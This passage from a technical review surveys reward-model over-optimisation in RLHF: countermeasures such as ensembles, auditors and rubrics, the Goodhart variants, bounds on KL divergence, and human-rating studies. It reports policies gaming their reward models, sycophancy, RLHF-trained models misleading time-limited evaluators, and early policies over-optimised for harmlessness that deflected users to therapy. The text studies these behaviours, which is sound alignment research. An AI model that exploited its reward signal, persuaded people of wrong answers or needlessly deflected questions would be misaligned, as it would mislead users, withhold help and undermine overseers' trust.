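Gao and colleagues had predicted that dividing a fixed distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd log k to the gold score. The gain from each added round would shrink, from 0.69βd for the second to 0.41βd for the third and 0.29βd for the fourth.

The predicted gain is much larger if the total distance can grow, because each round could then continue until its gain peaks before switching to the next reward model. Four rounds would produce four times the gain of one, at four times the distance.

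In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxies of 70 million or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the pairs, and the team trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

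In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large divergences and was higher than in the first round at the same divergence. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained in all of them.

The best results came from training each proxy on the comparisons from every round so far and restarting the policy from its original weights. The fourth-round proxy had four times as much data as the first-round proxy, which must account for some of the improvement. But proxies trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than in the first round, so comparisons between recent answers helped even when the amount of data stayed the same.

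These diminishing gains resemble the logarithm in Gao's formula, but Wolf and colleagues did not fit the formula to their data. The formula assumes that the distances covered in different rounds can be added together, which doesn't hold for their best design because it restarts the policy each round. The design closest to the formula, in which each round continues from the previous policy, did worst. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

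One reason may be that 6,000 steps took the policy well past its peak in the first round, and later reward models could not reverse the decline. When each round started partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy, performance improved steadily on average, though not in the runs that had declined most. A fairer test of βd log k would stop every round near its peak before collecting new comparisons.

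### Reward models that write out their judgement

The reward models described so far return a number. A generative reward model is a language model that reads two answers and writes which is better, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether the reasoning makes such a model a better guide for training.

The task was creative writing. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. This judge labelled the training data for smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first. The team used both kinds to train policies of up to 8 billion parameters with an online form of DPO, in which the current policy writes new pairs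 for the judge to compare throughout training.

The judges that reasoned were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size, but training with them usually produced worse policies. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge had the higher peak gold rating. Its average advantage across all eight was 126 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale corresponds to winning about 67% of the time. The statistical intervals excluded zero in five of the eight. Policies trained with the reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for those trained with verdict-only judges.

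Higher accuracy didn't always help, even within one type of judge. Among versions of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge saved during its training, one with 79.2% accuracy worked better for training other models than a later one with 82.3%.

A larger judge usually helped. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, increasing the verdict-only judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719. The benefit was less consistent for reasoning judges: the 8-billion-parameter version slightly beat the 14-billion one.

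Policy size also affected the timing of the peak. Under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and an 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130. Gao and colleagues had seen no such shift, but they measured progress by KL divergence rather than steps, and a larger policy might reach the same divergence in fewer steps.

In a separate test with a verdict-only judge, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.002 loosened the constraint and raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. Developers who stop early as a precaution can therefore miss large gains.

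The comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because Raychev and colleagues trained the verdict-only judges with supervised fine-tuning and the reasoning judges with reinforcement learning. The gold judge was also a verdict-only model from the same Qwen3 family, so it may share biases with the verdict-only proxies. When a different and much larger Qwen3 model compared stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the story from the policy trained with a verdict-only judge in just 42 of 80 cases.

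Repetition in the stories is another reason for caution. In one configuration, 94% of the outputs from the verdict-only policy at its peak opened with the same line. A judge that compares two stories for one prompt can't detect repetition across prompts, so the gold rating can rise despite it.

### Combining several reward models

A countermeasure can raise the peak of the gold curve, move the peak to a larger d, or stop the policy sooner on the same curve. In Gao's experiments, a KL penalty only stopped the policy sooner. In 2023, Coste and colleagues tried to change the curve itself by training five reward models on the same comparisons, with different random seeds, and combining their scores in three ways: taking the average, taking the lowest score (worst-case optimisation), and taking the average minus λ times the variance, so that disagreement between the models lowers the reward.

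Suppose four models score an answer at 1 and the fifth mistakenly scores it at 6, while all five score a second answer at 1.5. The first answer wins on the average, 2 to 1.5, but loses under the worst-case rule, 1 to 1.5. It also loses under the third rule with λ = 0.5, because its variance of 4 reduces its score to 0.

With best-of-n, gold scores under the worst-case and variance rules did not decline up to the experiment's limit of 8.4 nats, even with a quarter of the labels deliberately flipped. Scores under the averaging rule did decline with the flipped labels. All three rules ended with higher gold scores than the typical single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. These percentages compare final scores, so they combine any rise in the peak with the decline that the ensemble avoided.

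The two cautious rules gave weaker protection with PPO. They reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when the team added a KL penalty of 0.01. This combination did not noticeably lower the gold score, unlike the penalty of 0.2 needed with a single reward model. Four or five reward models gave most of the benefit.

An ensemble can detect a mistake only if its members disagree about it. If they all learned from the same raters to reward flattery, they will agree, and the variance in their scores will stay low. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

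In the same year, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed changing the reinforcement learning step instead, in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. Their method uses constraints, which set a limit, whereas a penalty only discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point. A limit on a single proxy score could hold the policy where true quality peaks, if developers knew where that was, but it would not raise the peak.

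In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) include an averaged ensemble among their baselines. Their method first trains one model to find answers that the reward model overrates. Alongside it, they train an "auditor", a classifier that uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate whether an answer's score is legitimate. During the main training run, they multiply the policy's original reward by a power of that estimate, so suspicious answers receive little reward.

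Their results for Llama-3.1-8B include a test of sycophancy, which measures how often the model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees:

| Training | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness score | Win rate against the starting model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1 | 44.8 | – |
| PPO | 67.6 | 79.2 | 62.3 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 62.8 |
| PPO with averaged ensemble | 49.8 | 66.9 | 64.1 |
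| PPO with auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 71.8 |

The KL penalty and the ensemble both reduced sycophancy but lost much of the gain in helpfulness. The auditor kept nearly all of that gain, but it had the advantage of learning from good examples that Beigi and colleagues had checked with task-specific measures of truth. The ensemble also used plain averaging, the least protective of Coste's three rules. The table gives only one result per method, so it doesn't show whether the auditor moved the peak or how it would perform with longer training.

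### Rubrics that separate the best answers

Strong optimisation concentrates a policy on the answers with the highest scores, so scoring errors among those answers matter most. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated that a proxy that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly can still bring the win rate close to its maximum at moderate KL divergence. They then built a reward intended to be accurate for those top answers.

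Their reward comes from a rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria written for each prompt. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. With weights of 3, 3 and 1, an answer that meets the first and last criteria scores 4/7, or about 0.57.

GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric from the prompt alone. Over several rounds, it then compared the two highest-scoring answers in a pool written by strong models and added criteria to separate them. For one medical question, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about the need for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

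The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each kind of rubric, and GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the same model. These are the win rates, in per cent:

| Training | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on strong answers | 35.9 | 25.8 | 26.0 |
| First rubric | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 |
| Rubric refined on one pair of weaker answers | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 |
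| Rubric refined on four varied pairs of strong answers | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 |

Policies trained with the first rubrics did worse than simple imitation on general and health prompts. In longer runs on health and finance, their win rates peaked early and then fell quickly. With the refined rubrics, win rates stayed higher for much longer and declined only late in training.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the win rates share the weakness of other synthetic gold scores. Two professional benchmarks with expert-written criteria provide an outside check. The HealthBench score rose from 0.300 with the first rubric to 0.351 with the refined one, and both benchmarks showed the same delay in the decline.

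The evidence that accuracy among the best answers caused the improvement is less clear. On pairs of strong answers, agreement with GPT-4.1 rose from 40.3% to 47.9%, with ties counted as errors. Rubrics refined on four less varied pairs reached 49.2%, but the policies trained with them were slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues also classified the refinements made to the health rubrics. Only 0.5% concerned tone or the quality of communication, so the refinements mostly made the scoring of content more precise.

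### Effects on the peak

The experiments used different models and gold measures, so the table below compares the direction of each effect and not its size.

| Countermeasure | Height of the gold curve | Start of the decline |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty (Gao and colleagues) | Unchanged at a given distance | Unchanged, but training stops sooner |
| Length penalty in DPO (Rafailov and colleagues) | Lower at small distances | Decline remains |
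| New reward model each round (Wolf and colleagues) | Higher, with little gain after three rounds | Later, with a small decline remaining |
| Cautious ensemble with best-of-n (Coste and colleagues) | Higher at the end of optimisation | Beyond 8.4 nats, if at all |
| Cautious ensemble with PPO (Coste and colleagues) | Higher at the end of optimisation | Smaller decline, and none with a small KL penalty |
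| Auditor (Beigi and colleagues) | Higher win rate at the one point measured | Not measured |
| Refined rubrics (Zhang and colleagues) | Higher | Later in training, with distance not measured |

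## Why the curves bend

Some errors in a reward model only waste part of the optimisation, so true quality rises more slowly than the proxy reward, while others make quality fall. Which happens depends on how large the errors can get and whether they inflate the scores of good answers or bad ones.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a goal and its proxy.

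In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy score also selects for positive noise. For example, the student with the top mark in an exam was probably both able and lucky, and will tend to do a little worse in the next one.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The learned relationship may have been too simple, as when a straight line fits a short stretch of a curve, or the relationship itself may change, as when the wind is too fast for an instrument to measure. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep adding text after it has stopped helping. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents,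 relates regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation.

In causal Goodhart, changing the proxy does not change the goal. For example, informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but padding an answer makes it longer without making it more informative.

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. The equivalent here would be a policy that deliberately manipulates its reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this.

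Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in their gold scores, and most of the β term in their fitted curves, to extremal Goodhart. They link regressional Goodhart to α, the steady gain per unit of distance. Both links are interpretations, because the experiments did not vary the two effects separately.

### Noise alone only slows the gain

Let X be an answer's gold reward and Z an independent error, so that the proxy reward is X + Z. If both follow bell curves with an average of zero, the expected gold reward of an answer with proxy reward u is

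E[X | X + Z = u] = u × Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)).

When the gold reward and the noise have equal variance, the expected gold reward is half the proxy score. An answer that scores 3 on the proxy has an expected gold reward of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is noise. If the noise has nine times the variance of the gold reward, only a tenth of the proxy's gain is real.

The fraction is never negative, so a higher proxy reward always means a higher expected gold reward, however noisy the proxy is. Regressional Goodhart of this kind can make optimisation inefficient but can't reduce quality. Gao and colleagues concluded that their falling curves must involve either a different kind of noise or a different Goodhart effect.

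### The most that a policy can gain

Aouad and colleagues prove that even a perfect proxy allows only a limited gain at a given KL divergence. Suppose that gold rewards R under the starting policy π₀ are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let K be the KL divergence of a new policy π from π₀, and Δ its gain in average gold reward.

The proof uses the entropy inequality, which holds for any function f of the answer:

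average of f under π ≤ K + log(average of exp(f) under π₀).

Multiplying each answer's probability under π₀ by exp(f) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one gives a new distribution. The KL divergence of π from this distribution equals the right-hand side of the inequality minus the left, so the inequality holds because a KL divergence is never negative.

Now set f = s(R − μ), where s is any positive number. The left-hand side becomes sΔ. For a bell curve, the average of exp(s(R − μ)) is exp(s²σ²/2), so the inequality becomes sΔ ≤ K + s²σ²/2. Dividing by s gives

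Δ ≤ K/s + sσ²/2.

This holds for every s, and the right-hand side is smallest at s = √(2K)/σ, where both terms equal σ√(K/2). Therefore

Δ ≤ σ√(2K) = √2 × σ × d.

The limit on a policy's gain is a straight line when plotted against d, the square root of the KL divergence. At 4 nats, no policy can gain more than 2.8 standard deviations, and doubling that gain takes 16 nats. Best-of-n with a perfect proxy comes close to the limit. With 1,000 draws, it uses 5.9 nats, where the limit is 3.4 standard deviations. If the rewards follow a bell curve, its average gain is 3.2.

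By the same argument applied to −R, average quality can't fall more than σ√(2K) below its starting level. Where it lands between these two bounds depends on the proxy.

The second limit in Aouad and colleagues' law comes from the data. With M comparisons, and a fraction p of answers relevant to a given prompt, the policy can at best find the highest of about N = 2pM draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The chance that any of the N draws exceeds some high level x is at most N times the chance for one draw, which shrinks roughly like exp(−x²/2σ²). This bound falls to about one when x is about σ√(2 log N), so the attainable gain grows only with the square root of log M.

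The exact limit is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), which is the earlier limit with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. If 1% of answers are relevant and there are 100,000 comparisons, the gain can't exceed 3.9 standard deviations, and a KL divergence above 7.6 nats can't raise that limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit to 4.5 standard deviations.

### Rare but enormous errors

The proof above requires the average of exp(sR) to be finite. For some distributions it is infinite for every positive s, because extreme values are too common. Statisticians call these distributions heavy-tailed, unlike the bell curve, which is light-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

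In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is the reward model's error. If X is heavy-tailed and V is light-tailed, what they call catastrophic Goodhart is possible, meaning that some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence close to zero, but no more utility than the starting policy.

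Suppose we train the policy so that its answers have errors above a high threshold T with probability 1/T. The answers with errors above T add roughly 1 or more to the average proxy reward, because each contributes at least T. The table shows the KL divergence this requires for three illustrative error distributions.

| Chance that the error exceeds x | KL divergence at T = 100 (nats) | KL divergence at T = 1,000 (nats) |
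|---|---|---|
| 1/x³ (heavy-tailed) | 0.08 | 0.013 |
| exp(−x) (light-tailed) | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Standard bell curve (light-tailed) | 50 | 500 |

With the heavy-tailed distribution, the policy's KL divergence from the original shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. The policy behaves normally almost all the time and occasionally produces an answer with an extremely high score. A KL penalty barely discourages this, and average utility stays almost the same because the policy has barely changed.

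This result holds even when the error depends on utility. But it shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary RLHF with a fixed penalty would let both the reward and the KL divergence grow, which could still raise utility. They consider catastrophic Goodhart more likely when developers hold the KL divergence to a fixed target.

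Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises average utility without limit. They also consider a simpler form of optimisation, which accepts only answers with a proxy reward above some threshold. As the threshold rises, average utility again grows without limit if the independent errors are light-tailed, but returns to its starting value if they are sufficiently heavy-tailed.

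Independent heavy-tailed errors can make answer quality rise and then fall, but not below its starting level, because for any given error a better answer has a higher proxy reward and so is more likely to pass the selection threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful.

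One remedy is to measure the policy's movement with Rényi divergence instead of KL divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the logarithm after averaging, so a rare answer that has become a million times more probable counts for much more. In the heavy-tailed row of the table, this divergence would be 4.6 nats at T = 100 and 6.9 at T = 1,000, so it rises with the threshold instead of vanishing. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the reward gain finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards. In the paper's experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties also kept proxy and gold rewards in closer agreement than a KL penalty did.

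### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat roughly followed a bell curve. Scores for random strings of tokens were also consistent with light tails, though one model gave an ambiguous result. A search for high-scoring strings found none that a policy could usefully exploit. Using the best string in 1% of answers would have taken 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, so it does not rule out heavy tails.

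If errors are usually light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain why Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors were not independent of quality, because the features that earn undeserved reward may also make answers worse. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might instead have had heavy-tailed errors.

Dependence can cause a decline even when errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a standard bell curve. Answers within one standard deviation of average have noisy proxy scores, with an error whose standard deviation is 2, while all other answers have exact scores. Accepting only answers with a proxy score above 1 gives an average quality of 0.74. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers the average to 0.34, because answers that are truly that good are much rarer than ordinary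 answers with a large error. At still higher thresholds, the average creeps back up towards 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the noisy answers, those with quality near 1 need the smallest errors to pass.)

The effect of increasing n in best-of-n depends on how average quality varies with an answer's rank on the proxy, because more draws move the selection towards higher ranks. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the decline in true quality to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They state a theorem that, for any bounded measure of quality, true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once.

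Under best-of-n sampling, quality can change direction more than once as n grows. Suppose an answer is acceptable only if its proxy score is in the top 1% or between the 60th and 80th percentiles. Best-of-n then gives an acceptable answer 21% of the time at n = 1, 33% at n = 3, 17% at n = 15 and 63% at n = 100, so the curve rises, falls and rises again. The curve changes direction at most once if average quality changes direction at most once as the proxy rank rises. Developers who stop at the first peak rely on this condition.

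### A worked example with three answers

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example small enough to calculate in full. A prompt has three possible answers, each with a true probability of being acceptable. The proxy reward is 0.6 times that probability plus 0.4 times a spurious score for an irrelevant feature that raters liked.

| Answer | Starting probability | Acceptability | Spurious score | Proxy reward |
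|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Under the starting policy, the proxy looks excellent. Its correlation with acceptability is 0.88, and only about 4% of answer pairs would include C, the answer it overrates.

As in the derivation of DPO, the ideal RLHF policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the penalty strength. β acts as a temperature, so lowering it concentrates the policy on the answers with the highest reward. Gans gives an acceptability of 0.743 with no optimisation and 0.4 as the penalty approaches zero. The same formula gives the values in between.

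| β | Probability of A | Probability of C | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy reward | Expected acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 49% | 2% | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 1 | 52% | 2% | 0.002 | 0.557 | 0.753 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 4% | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 92% | 7% | 0.60 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 23% | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 69% | 2.3 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
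| 0.002 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 3.9 | 0.640 | 0.401 |

At first, optimisation mostly moves probability from B to A, because A's reward is higher by 0.14. C's reward is only 0.02 higher than A's, and C starts out rare, so it gains little until β is also around 0.02. By then B has almost disappeared, and the proxy reward can only rise further if C replaces A. The proxy reward keeps rising as β falls, but expected acceptability peaks near β = 0.035, and below about β = 0.008 the policy is worse than it was before training.

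Gans also derives a general formula for this kind of proxy. With the weights above, training multiplies the probability of answers with acceptability q by two factors. The first is exp(0.6q/β), and the second is the average of exp(0.4s/β) among answers with that acceptability, where s is the spurious score. If s is unrelated to q, the second factor is the same at every q and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, so lowering β always improves acceptability. In the example, the answer with the lowest acceptability has the highest spurious score, so the second factor eventually outweighs the first as β falls.

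### Correctness and tone

The same mathematics shows when rewarding a pleasant tone would reduce correctness. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that, among a policy's answers to a prompt, correctness c and tone t each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have correlation ρ. The proxy reward is ac + bt, where a and b are positive weights. Its standard deviation is

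σ = √(a² + b² + 2abρ).

Multiplying probabilities by exp((ac + bt)/β) shifts these bell curves without changing their widths or correlation. Average correctness shifts by its covariance with the proxy, divided by β, which is (a + bρ)/β. The KL divergence is σ²/(2β²), so d = σ/(√2 × β). Replacing β with d gives

shift in correctness = √2 × d × (a + bρ)/σ.

The last factor, (a + bρ)/σ, is the correlation between correctness and the proxy reward. A correlation of 1 would give the largest gain that the entropy inequality allows.

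With a = 0.5 and b = 1, tone counts twice as much as correctness. The table shows the shifts at d = 2 (4 nats), in standard deviations of each quality.

| Correlation ρ | Shift in correctness | Shift in tone | Correctness as d grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.26 | +2.53 | Rises by 0.63 per unit of d |
| −0.5 | 0 | +2.45 | Stays level |
| −0.7 | −0.76 | +2.48 | Falls by 0.38 per unit of d |

When tone and correctness are unrelated, correctness improves even though the proxy favours tone. Only a fifth of the rise in the proxy reward comes from correctness, which follows from the regressional formula with tone as the noise. Correctness falls only if ρ is below −a/b, here −0.5, so friendlier answers would have to be substantially less correct among the policy's own answers to the same prompt. A correlation across different prompts would not show this, because optimisation shifts probability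 between answers to one prompt.

If the proxy score and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with a fixed correlation, expected true quality changes in a straight line as the proxy score rises. It can improve steadily or decline from the start, but it cannot rise and then fall. That pattern requires something else, such as a tone that does harm only in excess.

Suppose, for instance, that ρ = 0 but an answer's actual correctness is c − 0.1(t² − 1), so that an extreme tone in either direction causes mistakes. At distance d, average tone has shifted by 1.26d, which raises the average of t² by 1.6d². Average correctness therefore changes by

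0.63d − 0.16d².

This has the same form as the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n. It peaks at d = 2, or about 4 nats, and returns to its starting level at about d = 4. Tone and actual correctness would still be uncorrelated among the starting policy's answers, so their correlation would not predict the decline.

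## What real human ratings show, in experiments and in products

Stiennon and colleagues measured over-optimisation with human judges two years before Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the judge. Their labellers liked a policy's answers more after light optimisation and less after heavy optimisation, so the rise and fall is not just a product of synthetic gold scores. Few later studies trace the whole curve with human judges. Most compare a model before and after training, or ask people to choose between prepared answers.

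### People judging summaries

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or parts of words). They ran PPO several times against an early version of their reward model, with a different KL penalty each time, so that some policies moved much further from the starting policy than others. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. The resulting curve shows how the share of comparisons a policy won varied with its KL divergence from the starting policy.

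This share rose with light optimisation, but with heavier optimisation it fell below what the reward model predicted. Eventually, labellers liked the summaries less as the predicted preference rose. Summaries from a policy at 250 nats were long, poor and full of oddities, although they still gave the gist of the post.

This is the most direct human evidence that ratings rise and then fall as optimisation increases, but it comes from one task and one early reward model. Each point is also a separate training run, so some of the difference between neighbouring points could be chance. The decline was avoidable, since a 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained against a later reward model produced summaries that labellers preferred to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length.

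The team also ran best-of-n with up to 2,048 draws (6.6 nats of KL divergence) against three reward models and against ROUGE, a standard measure of how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one. Human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models. When best-of-n and PPO policies had the same average reward, labellers rated them similar in quality, although the PPO policies had a higher KL divergence. Gao and colleagues later saw much the same pattern with a synthetic gold score.

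Human judges also agree less about optimised answers. Two labellers made the same choice 71% of the time for pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, but 60% of the time (with a standard error of 6 points) for pairs from the RLHF policy of the same size. The reward model's agreement with labellers also fell, from 70% to 62%. Finding the point where human ratings peak therefore takes many comparisons between optimised answers, which people find harder to judge.

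### Testing with the other half of the data

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested for over-optimisation without collecting new human comparisons. Crowdworkers had already talked with Anthropic's models and at each step chosen the more helpful of two replies, or the more harmful one when their task was to provoke bad behaviour. The team split these comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimised policies against the first reward model and scored the answers with the second.

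The team plotted the average score against both the number of training samples and d. The two reward models agreed closely up to about 150,000 samples, after which the first gave higher scores than the second. Larger reward models were more robust. When the team trained policies against small reward models, the largest reward model, with 52 billion parameters, eventually gave the resulting policies low scores.

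Bai and colleagues call the gap between the two scores over-optimisation, but the scores can diverge without quality falling. The second score is also a model's prediction, not a human rating. The test can detect errors that depend on which comparisons a reward model was trained on, but, like an ensemble, it can't detect a preference shared by raters in both halves of the data, such as a liking for flattery. The team acknowledge that both models may fail in the same way, so true quality could have begun to fall before 150,000 samples.

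For much of training, the average reward rose in nearly a straight line against d. Bai and colleagues explain that a small change in the policy raises the reward in proportion to the size of the change, while KL divergence grows roughly with the square of that size. They guessed that the line might be an upper bound on the reward, and Aouad and colleagues later proved a straight-line limit for bell-curve rewards. The KL penalty had almost no effect on the result, because at 0.001 per nat and typically less than 100 nats of divergence, it reduced the reward by less than 0.1.

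Crowdworkers did judge some stages of training directly. Their helpfulness ratings rose substantially, but by less than the reward model predicted. The team also began collecting new comparisons from its latest policies about once a week. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred a policy trained on both old and new comparisons to one trained only on the original set. Wolf and colleagues found a similar benefit from new comparisons using a synthetic gold score.

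Some of the early policies advised users to seek therapy or professional help at any sign of displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised these policies for harmlessness and under-optimised them for helpfulness. A model can score very well on harmlessness by deflecting every sensitive question, which is much easier to learn than giving a useful answer.

### Approval and correctness measured separately

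A reward model can also score a fluent mistake above an honest admission of ignorance. In one of Bai's test cases, someone asks how US presidential elections work. The reward models scored a confident explanation with subtle errors well above an answer that apologised for not knowing and suggested a web search. This was their worst failure on a test where they were 86% accurate. However, RLHF improved the larger policies' scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, so the failure doesn't mean that preference training generally makes models less truthful.

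*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured approval and correctness separately on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelance evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, with the passage available. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was correct, and could run their own tests. The team sampled 250 questions for each task and did not tell the evaluators whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

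For the reading task, the team tried two reward models. One, the task-specific reward, was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. The other was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed two simple tests, which the team chose to imitate how people check code.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after (%) | Wrong answers accepted, before → after (%) |
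|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward, correctness did improve, and wrong answers misled the evaluators far less often. Unlike most synthetic experiments, the design has human judges and known correct answers, but two points per experiment are too few to locate a peak.

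The reading results also depended on what text the models received. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that neither reward model received the passage, only the question, the two options and the argument. The policy received just the opening of each passage, which by GPT-4o's assessment left out the information needed to answer in 86–88% of cases. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not check its answers against the passage. In the earlier illustration, where the proxy reward is ac + bt, this amounts to setting a to zero. Optimisation then makes answers more convincing without changing their correctness, unless the two are correlated.

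Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward. With the original set-up, the proxy reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage accounts for most of the gain. However, accuracy no longer fell, which suggests that the original decline also depended on the older model or the lack of reasoning.

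This overturns the training result in one of the three experiments. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain models with the task-specific reward or on programming. They did find that about a third of the programming prompts were also cut short. They report that Wen's first author defended the missing passage by saying that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. Wen's ratings still show that optimising against a judge with no access to the facts can produce answers that mislead people who do have access, at least when they have little time. The ratings are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where the reward model usually receives the same material as the policy.

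### How often raters choose agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a regression predicted the human choice from these labels. Its predictions were correct for 71.3% of unseen pairs, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but raters also favoured truthfulness when other features were equal.

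These two preferences conflict when the user is wrong. To study this, the team wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and prepared three kinds of answer: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive endorsement of the misconception. For each endorsement, they used the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so it was far more polished than a typical sycophantic answer.

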